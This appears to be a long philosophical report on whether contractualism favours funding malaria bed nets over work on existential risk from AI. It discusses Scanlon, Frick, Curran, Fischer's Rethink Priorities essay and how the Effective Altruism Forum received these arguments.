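Frick's proposal differs from the longtermist one in two ways that matter to a donor. First, humanity's final value does not grow in proportion to the number of people, so the enormous totals in Greaves and MacAskill's argument do not apply to it. A modest population that flourished for a long time might preserve most of that value. Second, the value does not strengthen any individual's claim, because it lies outside what people owe to each other, the only part of morality that Scanlon's theory covers.

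Frick does not say how weighty the reasons given by humanity's final value are, or exactly what they are reasons to do. In cases like Miners he lets the total loss of life override the strongest individual claim, and he could let humanity's final value do the same. But then he would need to say how much weight to give a one-in-100,000 chance of preserving that value, and whether it is enough to justify leaving hundreds of children to die. Without an answer, a donor cannot use final value to decide what to fund, even though it explains why extinction would be worse than the deaths it involves.

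Scanlon allows impersonal values to count only indirectly, through the people who care about them. According to Finneron-Burns's article, animals' pain may not be a ground for rejecting a principle, but a person who cares about animals can object to a principle that stops her from living by that concern. Likewise, someone devoted to humanity's survival could object to a principle that forbade her to work for it. Her claim is to some freedom in how she spends her own life and money. It would not require anyone else to join her, and it must be weighed against the claims of people who will die without her help.

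### Whoever comes to exist

A further proposal gives claims to future people regardless of who they turn out to be. It answers the non-identity problem, which arises because what we do now affects who is born. A child conceived a month later would have come from a different egg and been a different person. A policy that changes how people work, travel and meet will therefore change who exists after a few generations. If it also leaves the world in a bad state, the people living then cannot say that it made them worse off, because without it they would never have been born, and their lives are still worth living.

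In a paper in Campbell and Torpman's volume, Emil Andersson, Gustaf Arrhenius and Tim Campbell show why this is awkward for contractualism. Suppose we can create either of two populations of the same size, made up of different people. Everyone would have an excellent life in the first and a life barely worth living in the second. Choosing the second would plainly be wrong, but nobody in it would be worse off than they would otherwise have been, so nobody seems to have a claim against the choice. Scanlon was unsure in 1982 how the theory could handle such cases. In 2021 he hesitantly suggested that the relevant objections might be those that anyone would have "in virtue of being in a certain position".

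Rahul Kumar had already developed an idea of this kind. A couple planning a family owe care to their future child, whoever that turns out to be. Kumar calls the future child's position a standpoint, and holds that people can reject a principle on behalf of a standpoint before anyone occupies it. In Caspar Hare's version, we should care how things go for whoever will live in the future without needing to know who they will be, just as a hospital can improve things for next year's patients before knowing who they are. Both proposals explain why it is wrong to leave later generations a ruined world.

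Standpoints are much less helpful with extinction, because if humanity dies out nobody will occupy them. Kumar argues that we can wrong people without harming them, for example by acting negligently towards them when luck prevents any damage. Beard and Kaczmarek report that Finneron-Burns accepts this but replies that a standpoint describes a position actual people could occupy, and that an interest in existing cannot be part of it.

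Andersson and colleagues find that standpoints are a problem whenever the size of the population can vary, because the verdict depends on how they are matched. Suppose that either 100 people could exist, each with a life worth 8, or 200 people could exist, half with lives worth 10 and half with lives worth 1. The larger group is better if the 100 standpoints are matched with its better-off half, and worse if they are matched with its worse-off half. Kumar gives no clear way to choose. Matching them with the worst off and ignoring everybody left over would settle the choice, but it would imply that it is better for any number of people to suffer horribly than for one person to suffer slightly more.

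To avoid that result, one could also count people who would exist in only one of the populations, and treat a happy person's non-existence as a loss. This would give a claim to the people whom extinction would prevent from existing. But it would do so by adding up gains and losses across different people, which contractualists set out to avoid.

### Why full claims would change so little

Curran sets these problems aside by following Hare and Kumar in giving future people full claims. Curran also assumes that present choices don't affect how many people will exist. Both assumptions favour longtermists, but Curran argues that future people's claims are still weak because we have limited control over the far future.

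The assumption about numbers fails for extinction, and Curran accepts that a complete contractualist account would have to drop it. But dropping it does not seem to threaten the argument, because the case for preventing extinction gets weaker if people who might never exist have weaker claims than people who certainly will, or no claims at all.

Some longtermists want to help the future more predictably by funding research, health or literacy to speed up progress, so that everyone later on lives in better conditions. Curran notes that we might be fairly confident of succeeding, but that bringing progress forward by, say, five years would probably improve each person's life only slightly. Each person's claim is then weak because the benefit is small, even if it is likely.

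Granting future people full claims adds more claims without making anyone's claim stronger. If claims can't be added up, the extra claims don't affect the choice between bed nets and preventing extinction. Under partial aggregation, they matter only if they are strong enough to be relevant. In that case, there may already be enough living people to favor preventing extinction over buying nets, as in the example of the whole AI field's $1 billion.

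Counting future people could still change the answer in some cases between these extremes. Suppose that cutting everyone's risk by 1 in 1,000 costs $40 billion. That would save eight million living people in expectation, while the same money would save nearly 11 million if all of it could be spent on nets at the Ituri price. The claims to the cut in risk are just strong enough to be relevant on the made-up threshold of one tenth. The case for nets would be stronger if only living people counted, but the case for cutting the risk would be far stronger if 10¹⁴ future people had equally strong claims.

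### An essay that excludes impersonal value altogether

In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum invited responses to a series of posts by Anthony DiGiovanni for its Cluelessness Critiques Week. DiGiovanni argues that we understand the consequences of our actions too poorly for an impartial altruist to be justified in preferring any action to another. One of the competition essays replies that we need not weigh all the consequences, because no amount of impersonal value can count against a claim.

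The argument combines Frick's explanation of why we have no duty to create happy people with the idea of irrelevance from partial aggregation. On Frick's account, our reason is to make sure that anyone we create has a good life, and we can satisfy it by creating nobody, just as we can avoid breaking promises by making none. The essay then treats the happiness of people who might never exist as irrelevant whenever anyone has a claim. But people who do come to exist will have claims as strong as anyone's.

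The essay concludes that we have a duty not to impose foreseeable catastrophic harm on whoever lives in the future. It argues that this duty clearly rules out unchecked carbon emissions, which are very likely to harm people in ways that scientists understand. Work on AI has to meet a higher standard, because its supporters must show that it would reduce the risk rather than increase it.

This duty applies more naturally to companies and governments that create dangers than to a donor, because buying bed nets doesn't impose a catastrophe on anyone. The essay also accepts that, as Curran argues, a speculative project gives each future person only a weak claim. It therefore offers little reason to put such projects ahead of saving lives.

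On one contractualist view, nobody would be wronged if everyone alive freely chose to have no more children and humanity ended painlessly. Something of immense value might be lost, but the loss would not be an injustice. Finneron-Burns reaches much the same conclusion. Defenders of either view can add that any likely extinction would kill people who have strong claims against it.

Partial aggregation excludes headaches when the competing claim is against death, but the essay's harsher rule excludes impersonal value however weak the competing claim is. Suppose that humanity is about to come to a gentle end that nobody minds, and you can either cure one person's headache or ensure that people flourish for another million years. Only the person with the headache has a claim, because the future people would otherwise never exist, so the rule requires you to cure the headache.

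## Whether contractualism governs a donor's choice among causes

Scanlon's theory covers only one part of morality, and a donor's choice of cause may fall partly outside it. Scanlon never held that people's claims are the only reasons for acting, so his theory does not imply that curing a headache matters more than humanity's future.

### One part of morality

Scanlon first presented contractualism as an account of all of morality, but by 1998 he had changed his mind, as he explains in *Morality and Responsibility* (2025). People also regard neglecting one's talents and not caring about one's children as moral faults, and his theory does not cover these. He therefore claimed to explain only the part of morality that he called "what we owe to each other". Derek Parfit suggested that this makes the theory trivial, because its subject is then whatever fits the theory. Scanlon replies that people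 have different reasons to care about the different kinds of fault, so these kinds are separate subjects.

Scanlon's 1998 book also leaves room for reasons that don't come from anyone's claims. Destroying an ancient tree may wrong nobody, but there can still be a serious reason not to do it. Scanlon mentions the survival of species, including our own, as something many people think we should protect for its own sake. He does not expect a theory of right and wrong to settle whether they are correct.

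This does not necessarily free donors from the argument for bed nets, because Scanlon also wants his theory to explain why moral standards are "normally overriding". If a donor owes it to a child to fund her net, the value of humanity's survival would not normally excuse refusing, but contractualism leaves the choice open when the donor owes the money to nobody.

### Rescue and helpfulness

Gilabert (2007), in *Contractualism and Poverty Relief*, sets out the two principles of aid that Scanlon accepts:

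- *Rescue.* It is wrong not to prevent something very bad, or not to relieve someone's desperate situation, if you could do it at slight or even moderate cost to yourself.
- *Helpfulness.* You should take other people's interests into account when that is very easy, even if they are not in desperate need. If you hear of a job that would suit a friend, you should mention it.

Liao (2002), in a review of *What We Owe to Each Other*, doubts that Helpfulness is a duty. A very rich person could buy a stranger a yacht to sail around the world and hardly notice the cost. That would be generous, but Liao doesn't think anyone could demand it.

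The principle of rescue matters more to donors, because it covers people who are starving, in great pain, living at bare subsistence or in immediate danger of death. Wenar applies it to the distant poor in *What we owe to distant others* (2003). Gilabert's example is Malawi in the mid-2000s, where about 900,000 people had HIV. Treatment cost $1 a day, twice the average income, and only about 400 people were getting it through the government's programme. People with HIV could reasonably reject a principle that made helping them praiseworthy but optional, because they had far more to lose than the people who could have paid.

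Rescue applies less clearly to giving someone a net than to giving a drug to someone who is already ill. By GiveWell's figures, only about 5,000 of the 300,000 children in the Ituri campaign would die of malaria without nets. Rescue applies even less clearly to funding AI work, because a single gift will almost certainly prevent nothing and most of the people it might protect are not in desperate need. One could reply that providing a small chance of averting a vast disaster also counts as preventing something very bad. Rescue is too loosely worded to settle that, so the dispute about small risks comes up again.

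It is also unclear how much Rescue demands. Scanlon takes account of what a person has already given, so that a long series of small requests cannot add up to an unlimited sacrifice. He also rejects, as "intolerably intrusive", a principle that would never let people favour their own interests over similar interests of strangers. Wenar thinks a rich man must give something to a destitute family at his door, but need not give up his fortune to bring them one extra penny. He finds no guidance in the theory for cases between those extremes. In *The demandingness of Scanlon's contractualism*, Ashford (2003) argues that in the world as it is, contractualist duties of aid are not much less demanding than utilitarian ones. Scanlon now accepts that his theory tends this way and regards this as a problem.

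Suppose Rescue requires a donor to give $5,000 a year, and she gives $8,000. On Wenar's reading, she owes the first $5,000 to people in desperate need. Nobody could demand the other $3,000, but it doesn't follow that she may spend it on any cause she likes.

### If donors owe nothing in particular

On some philosophers' views, the donor may give the $8,000 to either cause or keep all of it. Davis (2023), for example, defends rights minimalism, on which affluent people owe distant strangers nothing.

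*Rescue and the Duty to Aid* takes a less extreme position, separating a strict duty to rescue, which requires a particular act, from a looser duty to help the needy, which requires people to make this one of their aims but lets them decide how to pursue it. If charitable giving comes under the looser duty, a donor may choose between nets, cash and clubfoot treatment without comparing anyone's claims. AI work less clearly counts as helping the needy, since it protects rich and poor alike. But the donor could fulfil her duty with some of her money and spend the rest on reducing existential risk.

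Fischer and his co-author leave room for this answer, because they argue only about what donors should do if they ought to give at all. But the answer is hard to combine with Scanlon's theory, because Rescue requires some aid. It is more plausible for the last $3,000.

### If donors may keep the money but not give it anywhere

In *Whether and where to give*, Pummer (2016) argues that it can be wrong to give to the worse of two charities even if it would have been permissible to give nothing. A common example is the choice between spending $40,000 to train a guide dog for one blind person in the United States and spending it to help 2,000 blind people.

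The argument depends on what the donor gives up with each choice. According to a post on the Practical Ethics blog, a donor who keeps $200 can spend it on herself or the people close to her, but she gains nothing by picking one charity for distant strangers over another. Similarly, you may refuse to enter a burning building to save two strangers, but if you go in and could carry out both as easily as one, you may not leave one behind.

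A contractualist can adapt the argument:

1. The donor may keep her $3,000 because her own reasons for wanting it are strong enough to outweigh a child's claim to a net.
2. Once she decides to give it away, she loses the money whichever charity she chooses, so those reasons no longer count against the child.
3. Only the claims of the people she might help remain.
4. If the child's claim is the strongest, and weaker claims do not add up, the donor wrongs the child by funding AI work instead.

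This changes Pummer's argument considerably, because Pummer compares charities by how much good they do, but it makes no difference when everyone's claim is equally strong. The Rethink Priorities essay accepts that a donor who could just as easily help one more very poor person should do so, since the donor couldn't justify leaving that person out. But a donor who thinks AI work saves more lives in expectation could use Pummer's reasoning to conclude that buying nets is wrong. The argument may show that donors aren't free to choose any cause they like, but not which cause they should choose.

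The burning building example can't settle that either, because the rescuer can save both people. In a closer example, the rescuer must choose between helping a child who is calling from one room and searching the basement, where there is a tiny chance that hundreds of people are trapped. People who disagree about Arthur's ten patients will probably disagree about this example too.

Sinclair (2018), in *Are we conditionally obligated to be effective altruists?*, rejects the reasoning about the donor's sacrifice as "half-hearted non-consequentialism". On that reasoning, people should do the most good by default, and may do less mainly when the best option would require too great a sacrifice. Someone who rejects that default could say that the donor may keep her money because it is hers to use, and that this also entitles her to give it to a cause she believes in. The criticism applies less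 to the contractualist version, which starts from the child's claim rather than a duty to do the most good. But step 2 still depends on the assumption that the donor's sacrifice was the only thing that outweighed that claim.

The conditional duty also has an odd result when the donor cares only about AI and will spend the $3,000 on a holiday if she can't give it to AI work. She wrongs the child if she gives to AI work but wrongs nobody if she takes the holiday, even though the gift leaves the child very slightly better off by lowering the risk of an AI catastrophe that would kill the child too. This doesn't refute the duty, since the stranger you leave in the burning building is also no worse off than if you had stayed outside. But it is a good reason not to press donors so hard about where they give that they stop giving.

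### If what we owe comes first

Fischer and his co-author think the limits of Scanlon's theory make no practical difference. In their view, if we owe it to others to put global health ahead of existential risk, that is enough to guide a donor.

A commenter on the essay disagrees, arguing that what matters in practice is what we ought to do all things considered. Contractualism seems to the commenter a poor guide to that, because it leaves out the interests of animals and the overall value of outcomes. The commenter calls the second omission "entirely disqualifying". If contractualism turned out to be the truth about morality, the commenter would probably become "an amoralist of a sort", believing that other things matter so much more than what we owe to each other.

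Fischer offers two replies. A contractualist could say that what we owe to each other is the whole of morality. Alternatively, what we owe to each other may already take account of the rest of morality, and so deserve priority over it.

The first reply strengthens the objection, because it leaves no moral reason to spare animals or protect humanity's future except where some person has a claim. It also means abandoning Scanlon's own view of the ancient tree.

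The second is closer to Scanlon's view. Wenar explains that our duties to people in general take priority over friendship and family, but that any plausible account of those duties already makes room for such ties. Similarly, people could reasonably reject principles that left no room for art, science or the protection of nature. Once the principles of aid allow for these things, it seems fair to give those principles priority.

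But principles that leave more room for a donor's own values also require less of her. A donor devoted to humanity's survival could object to a principle that all her gifts must go to whoever has the strongest claim, much as she could object to never favouring her own interests. If her objection succeeds, she doesn't owe the money to the poor, so no duty takes priority over her chosen cause. If it fails, the principles leave little room for what she values. Fischer's reply is therefore fairly convincing for the $5,000 that Rescue requires, but much less so for the other $3,000.

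The reply also gives weight to humanity's future only because there are people who care about it, however many lives that future might contain. The commenter could hardly accept that. Standards that are only "normally" overriding also have exceptions. If a gift had a good chance of preventing extinction, few people would decline to make it because of a duty to buy nets. Contractualism cannot settle whether a one-in-100,000 chance is enough to justify an exception, because that depends on reasons outside the theory.

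### Foundations and governments

A private donor is free to keep her money largely because giving it away is a sacrifice for her. The trustees of a foundation can't appeal to that, because the money isn't theirs. They must spend it on charity and can decide only where it goes, so the conditional argument applies to everything they spend.

On the other hand, a foundation has usually said what its money is for, and donors and researchers rely on that. In Transmitter Room, Jones's agony overrides a promise to the viewers, but on the ex ante view a child's claim to a bed net is far weaker than Jones's claim, and a researcher who loses a salary loses more than a few minutes of football. If trustees could abandon their purpose whenever they found someone with a stronger claim, nobody could rely on a foundation for long-term work. This reasoning applies to trustees who keep to an existing purpose,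 but not to a founder who is still choosing one. A foundation's size may also matter, since one that spends billions on a single risk might reduce it enough to give each person a substantial claim.

Governments raise a different problem because Scanlon's principles are for individual conduct, unlike Rawls's principles of justice, which are for a society's basic institutions. Scanlon allows that his account can be "tightened" for more specific contexts, and Gilabert tries to do this for poverty. If most rich people ignore Rescue, those who obey it must either give much more than a moderate amount or let many people die. In Malawi, negotiations with international donors produced promises to treat only 25,000 of the 900,000 people with HIV. Gilabert concludes that the rich have a collective duty of justice to relieve extreme poverty, which institutions may enforce. A government can spread the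 cost through taxes, so the few who would give willingly don't have to pay for everyone else.

Governments also answer to their own citizens, who pay taxes partly for protection and could reasonably object if the state ignored a danger to them all. Private donors usually have not taken on this responsibility. A government may therefore have to pay for both poverty relief and protection against catastrophes, even if a donor is free to choose between them.

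### Injustice and special ties

Contractualism gives great weight to fairness, so perhaps donors should correct injustices before funding either bed nets or work on existential risk. American philanthropists, for example, could lobby for reparations to the descendants of slaves.

Fischer and his co-author test this idea with a case called Window/Agony. Bill has maliciously thrown a rock through Ann's window. He can either repair it or save Carl, a stranger, from a slow and agonising death. Ann has a valid claim to the repair, but they think Bill should save Carl, and that Ann would be wrong to insist that Bill fix her window instead.

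This shows that claims of justice do not always take priority, but they might still do so when much more than a window is at stake. Fischer and his co-author accept that slavery may give rise to very strong claims, but they doubt that anyone's claim to reparations is stronger than that of a child who would die of malaria without aid. However, a donor can't identify that child, and on the essay's own ex ante view a claim to a net is less than a hundredth as strong as one like Carl's. Claims to lobbying should also be discounted, because the lobbying might fail. The cases also differ in responsibility, since Bill broke the window himself, while a philanthropist may have had no part in the injustice.

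According to the essay, special ties such as shared citizenship may likewise strengthen a claim, but probably not enough to outweigh a much greater need. Helping homeless people in one's own country might still come before work on existential risk, because it does more for each person.

Suppose that repairing Ann's window would cost $300. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, giving that $300 to AI research would lower each person's risk from AI by about one in 330 billion, which comes to 0.024 lives saved in expectation among the eight billion people alive. By the same reasoning, if those people's claims cannot be added up, Bill should repair the window instead.

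## How effective altruists have received these arguments

Greaves and MacAskill want longtermism to appeal to people with very different moral views. They write as committed effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many who have argued that contractualists should reject longtermism also work in or near that movement.

### From working papers to a book

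Heikkinen drafted a critique in spring 2021, in reply to the 2019 version of Greaves and MacAskill's paper, which said very little about aggregation. Mogensen had criticised that version on other grounds but did not think aggregation was a serious problem for it. Heikkinen thought longtermists were neglecting the objection. The main works then appeared in this order:

| Date | Work | Where it appeared |
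|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Heikkinen on anti-aggregative views | Global Priorities Institute (GPI), University of Oxford |
| October 2022 | Curran on catastrophic risk | GPI |
| 2022 | Moreno on refusing all aggregation | *Intergenerational Justice Review* |
| By mid-October 2023 | Fischer and his co-author on contractualism and AMF | Rethink Priorities |
| 2024 | Francis on small risks of serious harm | GPI |
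| 23 March 2025 | Curran, revising the 2022 paper | *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* |
| By September 2025 | Curran on contractualism and future people | *Essays on Longtermism* (Oxford University Press) |

The last date comes from *Summary thread* (Tremlett, 2025), a forum page inviting the book's authors to introduce their chapters on 8 September.

The Rethink Priorities essay was part of a series called "Causes and Uncertainty: Rethinking Value in Expectation". The aims of the series were to consider alternatives to maximising expected value, including contractualism, and to check whether people who do maximise expected value have to put existential risk first.

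### Critics close to the movement

MacAskill co-founded GPI, which published three of these papers. GPI also gave Heikkinen's paper its 2022 prize for the best philosophy paper by a graduate student, as Heikkinen recalls in *Evaluating Strong Longtermism*. Heikkinen held a fellowship from the Forethought Foundation and had co-founded an animal charity aligned with effective altruism. Greaves co-edited *Essays on Longtermism*, in which Curran's chapter comes five places after Greaves and MacAskill's, according to the contents list at the bookseller Schweitzer Online. Fischer and his co-author thank Curran for feedback on their essay.

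Some of the criticism came from outside effective altruism. Moreno's paper appeared in a journal on justice between generations, and a British public research council funded Curran's article. But longtermists published and rewarded some of the most direct attacks on their own position, so it would be unfair to say they ignored the objection.

Curran grants that work on the far future usually does more good in expectation, and disputes only whether this makes it permissible to choose that work. As Heikkinen points out, this leaves effective altruists a way out. Their main question is what does the most good, and Greaves and MacAskill could lose the argument about obligation without changing their answer to it. An effective altruist could therefore accept everything Curran says and go on funding AI research, but would have to admit that doing so might be wrong.

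Heikkinen also tried to defend longtermism. The last chapter of the thesis that contained the prize-winning argument suggests treating longtermism as a public philosophy that guides institutions and public officials instead of individuals. This fits the idea that a government can justify protection against catastrophes to the taxpayers who receive it. But a health minister with dying patients faces the same choice as Arthur. Heikkinen said in February 2023 that the chapter still needed a lot of development.

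### What readers made of the essay

The Rethink Priorities essay drew 54 comments on the Effective Altruism Forum. Several readers accepted that contractualism favours people who need help now and concluded that contractualism must be wrong. They included the reader who devised Mary's billion-dollar cure and the one who worried that nobody would be left to work on climate change. Another reader raised the statistical lives problem by imagining two missiles, one certain to kill Bob, who is alone in a field, and the other certain to kill 1,000 unidentified people in large cities.

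The most persistent critic was a reader Fischer addresses as Jakob, who was writing a paper on similar questions. Jakob considered the problem of statistical lives close to a decisive argument against the ex ante view and did not know of anyone willing to accept what the view implies. Steuwer, who would let ten random people die to save Bob Johnson's leg, comes fairly close to accepting it.

Fischer called the problem "bad but not a dealbreaker". He thought that every moral theory has horrible implications, and that people who insist on a perfectly consistent one tend to accept things they ought to find horrifying. He preferred to use several flawed theories and look for actions that most of them support. Jakob agreed with that approach in general but thought the ex ante view deserved almost no weight. Jakob feared that people tend to give it too much, and suggested that it might be better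 to leave it out for now.

Fischer's tolerance of the ex ante view's bad verdicts is reasonable if the view captures something that other theories miss. He thinks it captures the idea that we should protect the people we know to be most vulnerable, even if that leaves everyone else somewhat worse off. But partial aggregation can also give priority to people in great danger, without always putting Bob ahead of the cities. The bad verdicts are therefore a stronger objection to the ex ante view than they would be if it were the only view that could give these people priority.

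### Does contractualism really lead to bednets?

Other readers criticized the essay's title. One, whom Fischer calls Aaron, found it misleading because the essay says contractualism does not put most of the global poverty work that effective altruists fund ahead of every alternative. Fischer agreed and offered a much longer title, to the effect that people with duties to help distant strangers should probably fulfil them through "high impact, high confidence interventions like AMF".

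A reader called Michael asked whether the worst-off people might need something else entirely. If some fates are worse than death, Michael suggested, donors might do better to:

- fight slavery and human trafficking
- reduce sexual violence
- treat cluster headaches and severe depression
- get prisoners out of Guantanamo Bay
- help countries take in more refugees.

Fischer admitted that he had taken effective altruists' usual charities as given. He said it would be surprising if effective altruists had already found the best projects for an aim they had never had in mind. This concession is significant because it limits the essay's conclusion to a comparison between two causes that people had chosen for other reasons.

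Zach, another reader, pointed out that contractualism is a broad family of theories, some of them equivalent to classical utilitarianism. Zach preferred versions that ask which principles people would choose, for instance behind a veil of ignorance, where they don't know who they will be. People who didn't know who they would be in Arthur's case would want him to fund the research, so existential risk can easily come first under that kind of contractualism. Fischer replied that the essay's summary was simplified and that its second section deals with principles.

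Two further exchanges concerned how much a person has at stake. A reader named David objected to dividing a future child's claim among all the children who might be born instead. He argued that nobody knows what he will be like in 20 years, yet we don't divide his claim to a decent old age among thousands of possible future Davids. Fischer answered that David will be the same person however much he changes, whereas a different sperm and egg would make a different child. This reply addresses the comparison but not David's practical worry that people who reasoned this way would hardly ever invest in anything that benefits later generations.

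Michael also wondered whether longer lives would change the result. If AI helps to cure ageing, people alive now might live for thousands of years, so each would lose far more in a catastrophe. But as Michael noted, a child who survives malaria might live that long too. Her claim to a bed net then grows in about the same proportion as everyone's claim to protection from AI, so the comparison stays about the same unless the AI work also makes the cure arrive sooner.

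### Looking for a better anti-aggregative view

Jakob did not want to give up limits on aggregation altogether. Jakob thought that the more plausible versions are compatible with work on existential risk, and that a small chance of a much better life might count for more than a football match or a mild headache. Jakob mentioned an unpublished paper by Tomi Francis with similar results, and Fischer said he would ask for the draft. The following year, GPI published a paper in which Francis argued that small risks to New Yorkers can outweigh certain death for 100 Texans.

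By 2024, readers who disliked both the ex ante view and full aggregation had a worked-out alternative that often supports preventing catastrophes. This makes Heikkinen's advice that longtermists argue for full aggregation, instead of trying to accommodate its opponents, look less necessary. The advice still has some force for people whose case depends on tiny probabilities and vast numbers of future lives, because many opponents of aggregation deny that people who may never exist have any claims.

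### What Fischer was trying to show

In the comments, Fischer said he had expected most readers to be sceptical of contractualism and was not trying to convert them. He argued that anyone who gives such views any weight probably shouldn't put all their resources into reducing existential risk.

Whether that follows depends on how a person should act when unsure which moral theory is right. Suppose a donor has $1 million. She thinks there is a 10% chance that contractualism is correct and that it favours nets, and a 90% chance that she should simply add up lives. She could respond in at least three ways:

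- *Divide the money in proportion.* She gives $100,000 to nets, which would save about 27 people at the Ituri price, and the rest to existential risk.
- *Follow the likelier theory.* She gives everything to existential risk.
- *Weigh each theory by its probability and by how much it says is at stake.* On Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious estimate, AI work does 4,000 times as much good as nets. For nets to win, contractualism would have to treat the choice as about 36,000 times as important as the good that the nets do according to the other theory.

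Only the first method clearly leads to Fischer's conclusion. The third needs a common scale for two theories that measure different things, and it is hard to see where that scale would come from. Fischer prefers actions that many theories support, but that preference doesn't determine what to do in this example, because the theories support different actions. Splitting the money would be a compromise that neither theory recommends.

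Anyone building a tool to divide a charitable budget among moral theories has to choose a method of this kind, and the choice can matter more than the weight given to contractualism. Under the second method, raising that weight from 10% to 40% changes nothing. Under the first, someone who shared Jakob's doubts and gave contractualism a weight of 0.1% would spend only $1,000 on nets, enough to protect about 31 children.

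### Essay contests and debates on the forum

*Mini summaries of GPI papers* gave forum readers a one-sentence version of Curran's conclusion that people sceptical of aggregation should also be sceptical of longtermism. The longer *Summary* explained the argument in detail.

The EA Forum's *Essays on Longtermism Competition*, which the book's editors helped to organise, invited responses to any chapter by 20 October 2025. Tremlett (2025), in *'Essays on Longtermism' Competition Winners*, counted 67 entries. The winners wrote about extreme suffering, fruit-picking as an existential risk and the preservation of information. Aaron Bergman's first-placed essay is closest to this report's subject, since it argues that utilitarians need not think enough happiness can make up for any amount of suffering. That argument limits trade-offs between happiness and suffering, but it isn't about what we can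 justify to each person.

One entry did discuss Curran's chapter. It presented the dispute as being about whether people who don't yet exist can have moral standing, with contractualists defending the living against hypothetical people. This misses the chapter's main argument, in which Curran grants future people full claims.

In a written symposium during one of the forum's debate weeks, MacAskill, Mogensen and other guests took questions on whether to prevent extinction or to improve the long-run future in other ways. Both options concern the distant future, so the participants had little reason to compare either with saving lives now. The idea behind the anti-aggregative objection still came up. When one participant used the value of a statistical life to estimate what Americans would pay to avoid a catastrophe, another doubted that the figure meant much, saying that the government would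 spend far more on a few hostages.

In August 2026, the competition essay on cluelessness drew on partial aggregation to argue that impersonal value never counts against a claim.

### Have the arguments moved any money?

It is hard to tell whether these arguments have influenced donors, because contractualists and people who count lives often recommend the same charities. GiveWell already recommended AMF in 2021, before any of these papers appeared. It justifies its more recent grants in Ituri and across the DRC by estimating the cost per death averted, which means adding up small benefits to hundreds of thousands of children. A contractualist may welcome those grants, but they are not evidence that contractualism influenced GiveWell.

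The theory also wouldn't change much within global health. When a reader named John asked how to choose between similar health projects, Fischer said that if two groups of equal size are at risk of death, the comparison would look very much like what effective altruists already do. It would be a clearer sign of influence if a funder moved money from existential risk to bed nets, or from bed nets to more certain and more expensive rescues, and cited the strength of each person's claim as the reason.

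The largest funders also have the best reason to think the argument doesn't apply to them. Michael gave the example of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that was then giving about $100 million a year to charities GiveWell recommends. Michael thought many people worried about AI would expect that sum, given once or every year for several years, to lower the risk by a percentage point, which a gift of $100,000 could hardly do. But Michael guessed that only a minority of those working on existential risk believed the foundation's whole endowment could lower the risk by 15 points, roughly as much as protection from malaria might lower the risk to someone with a weak immune system.
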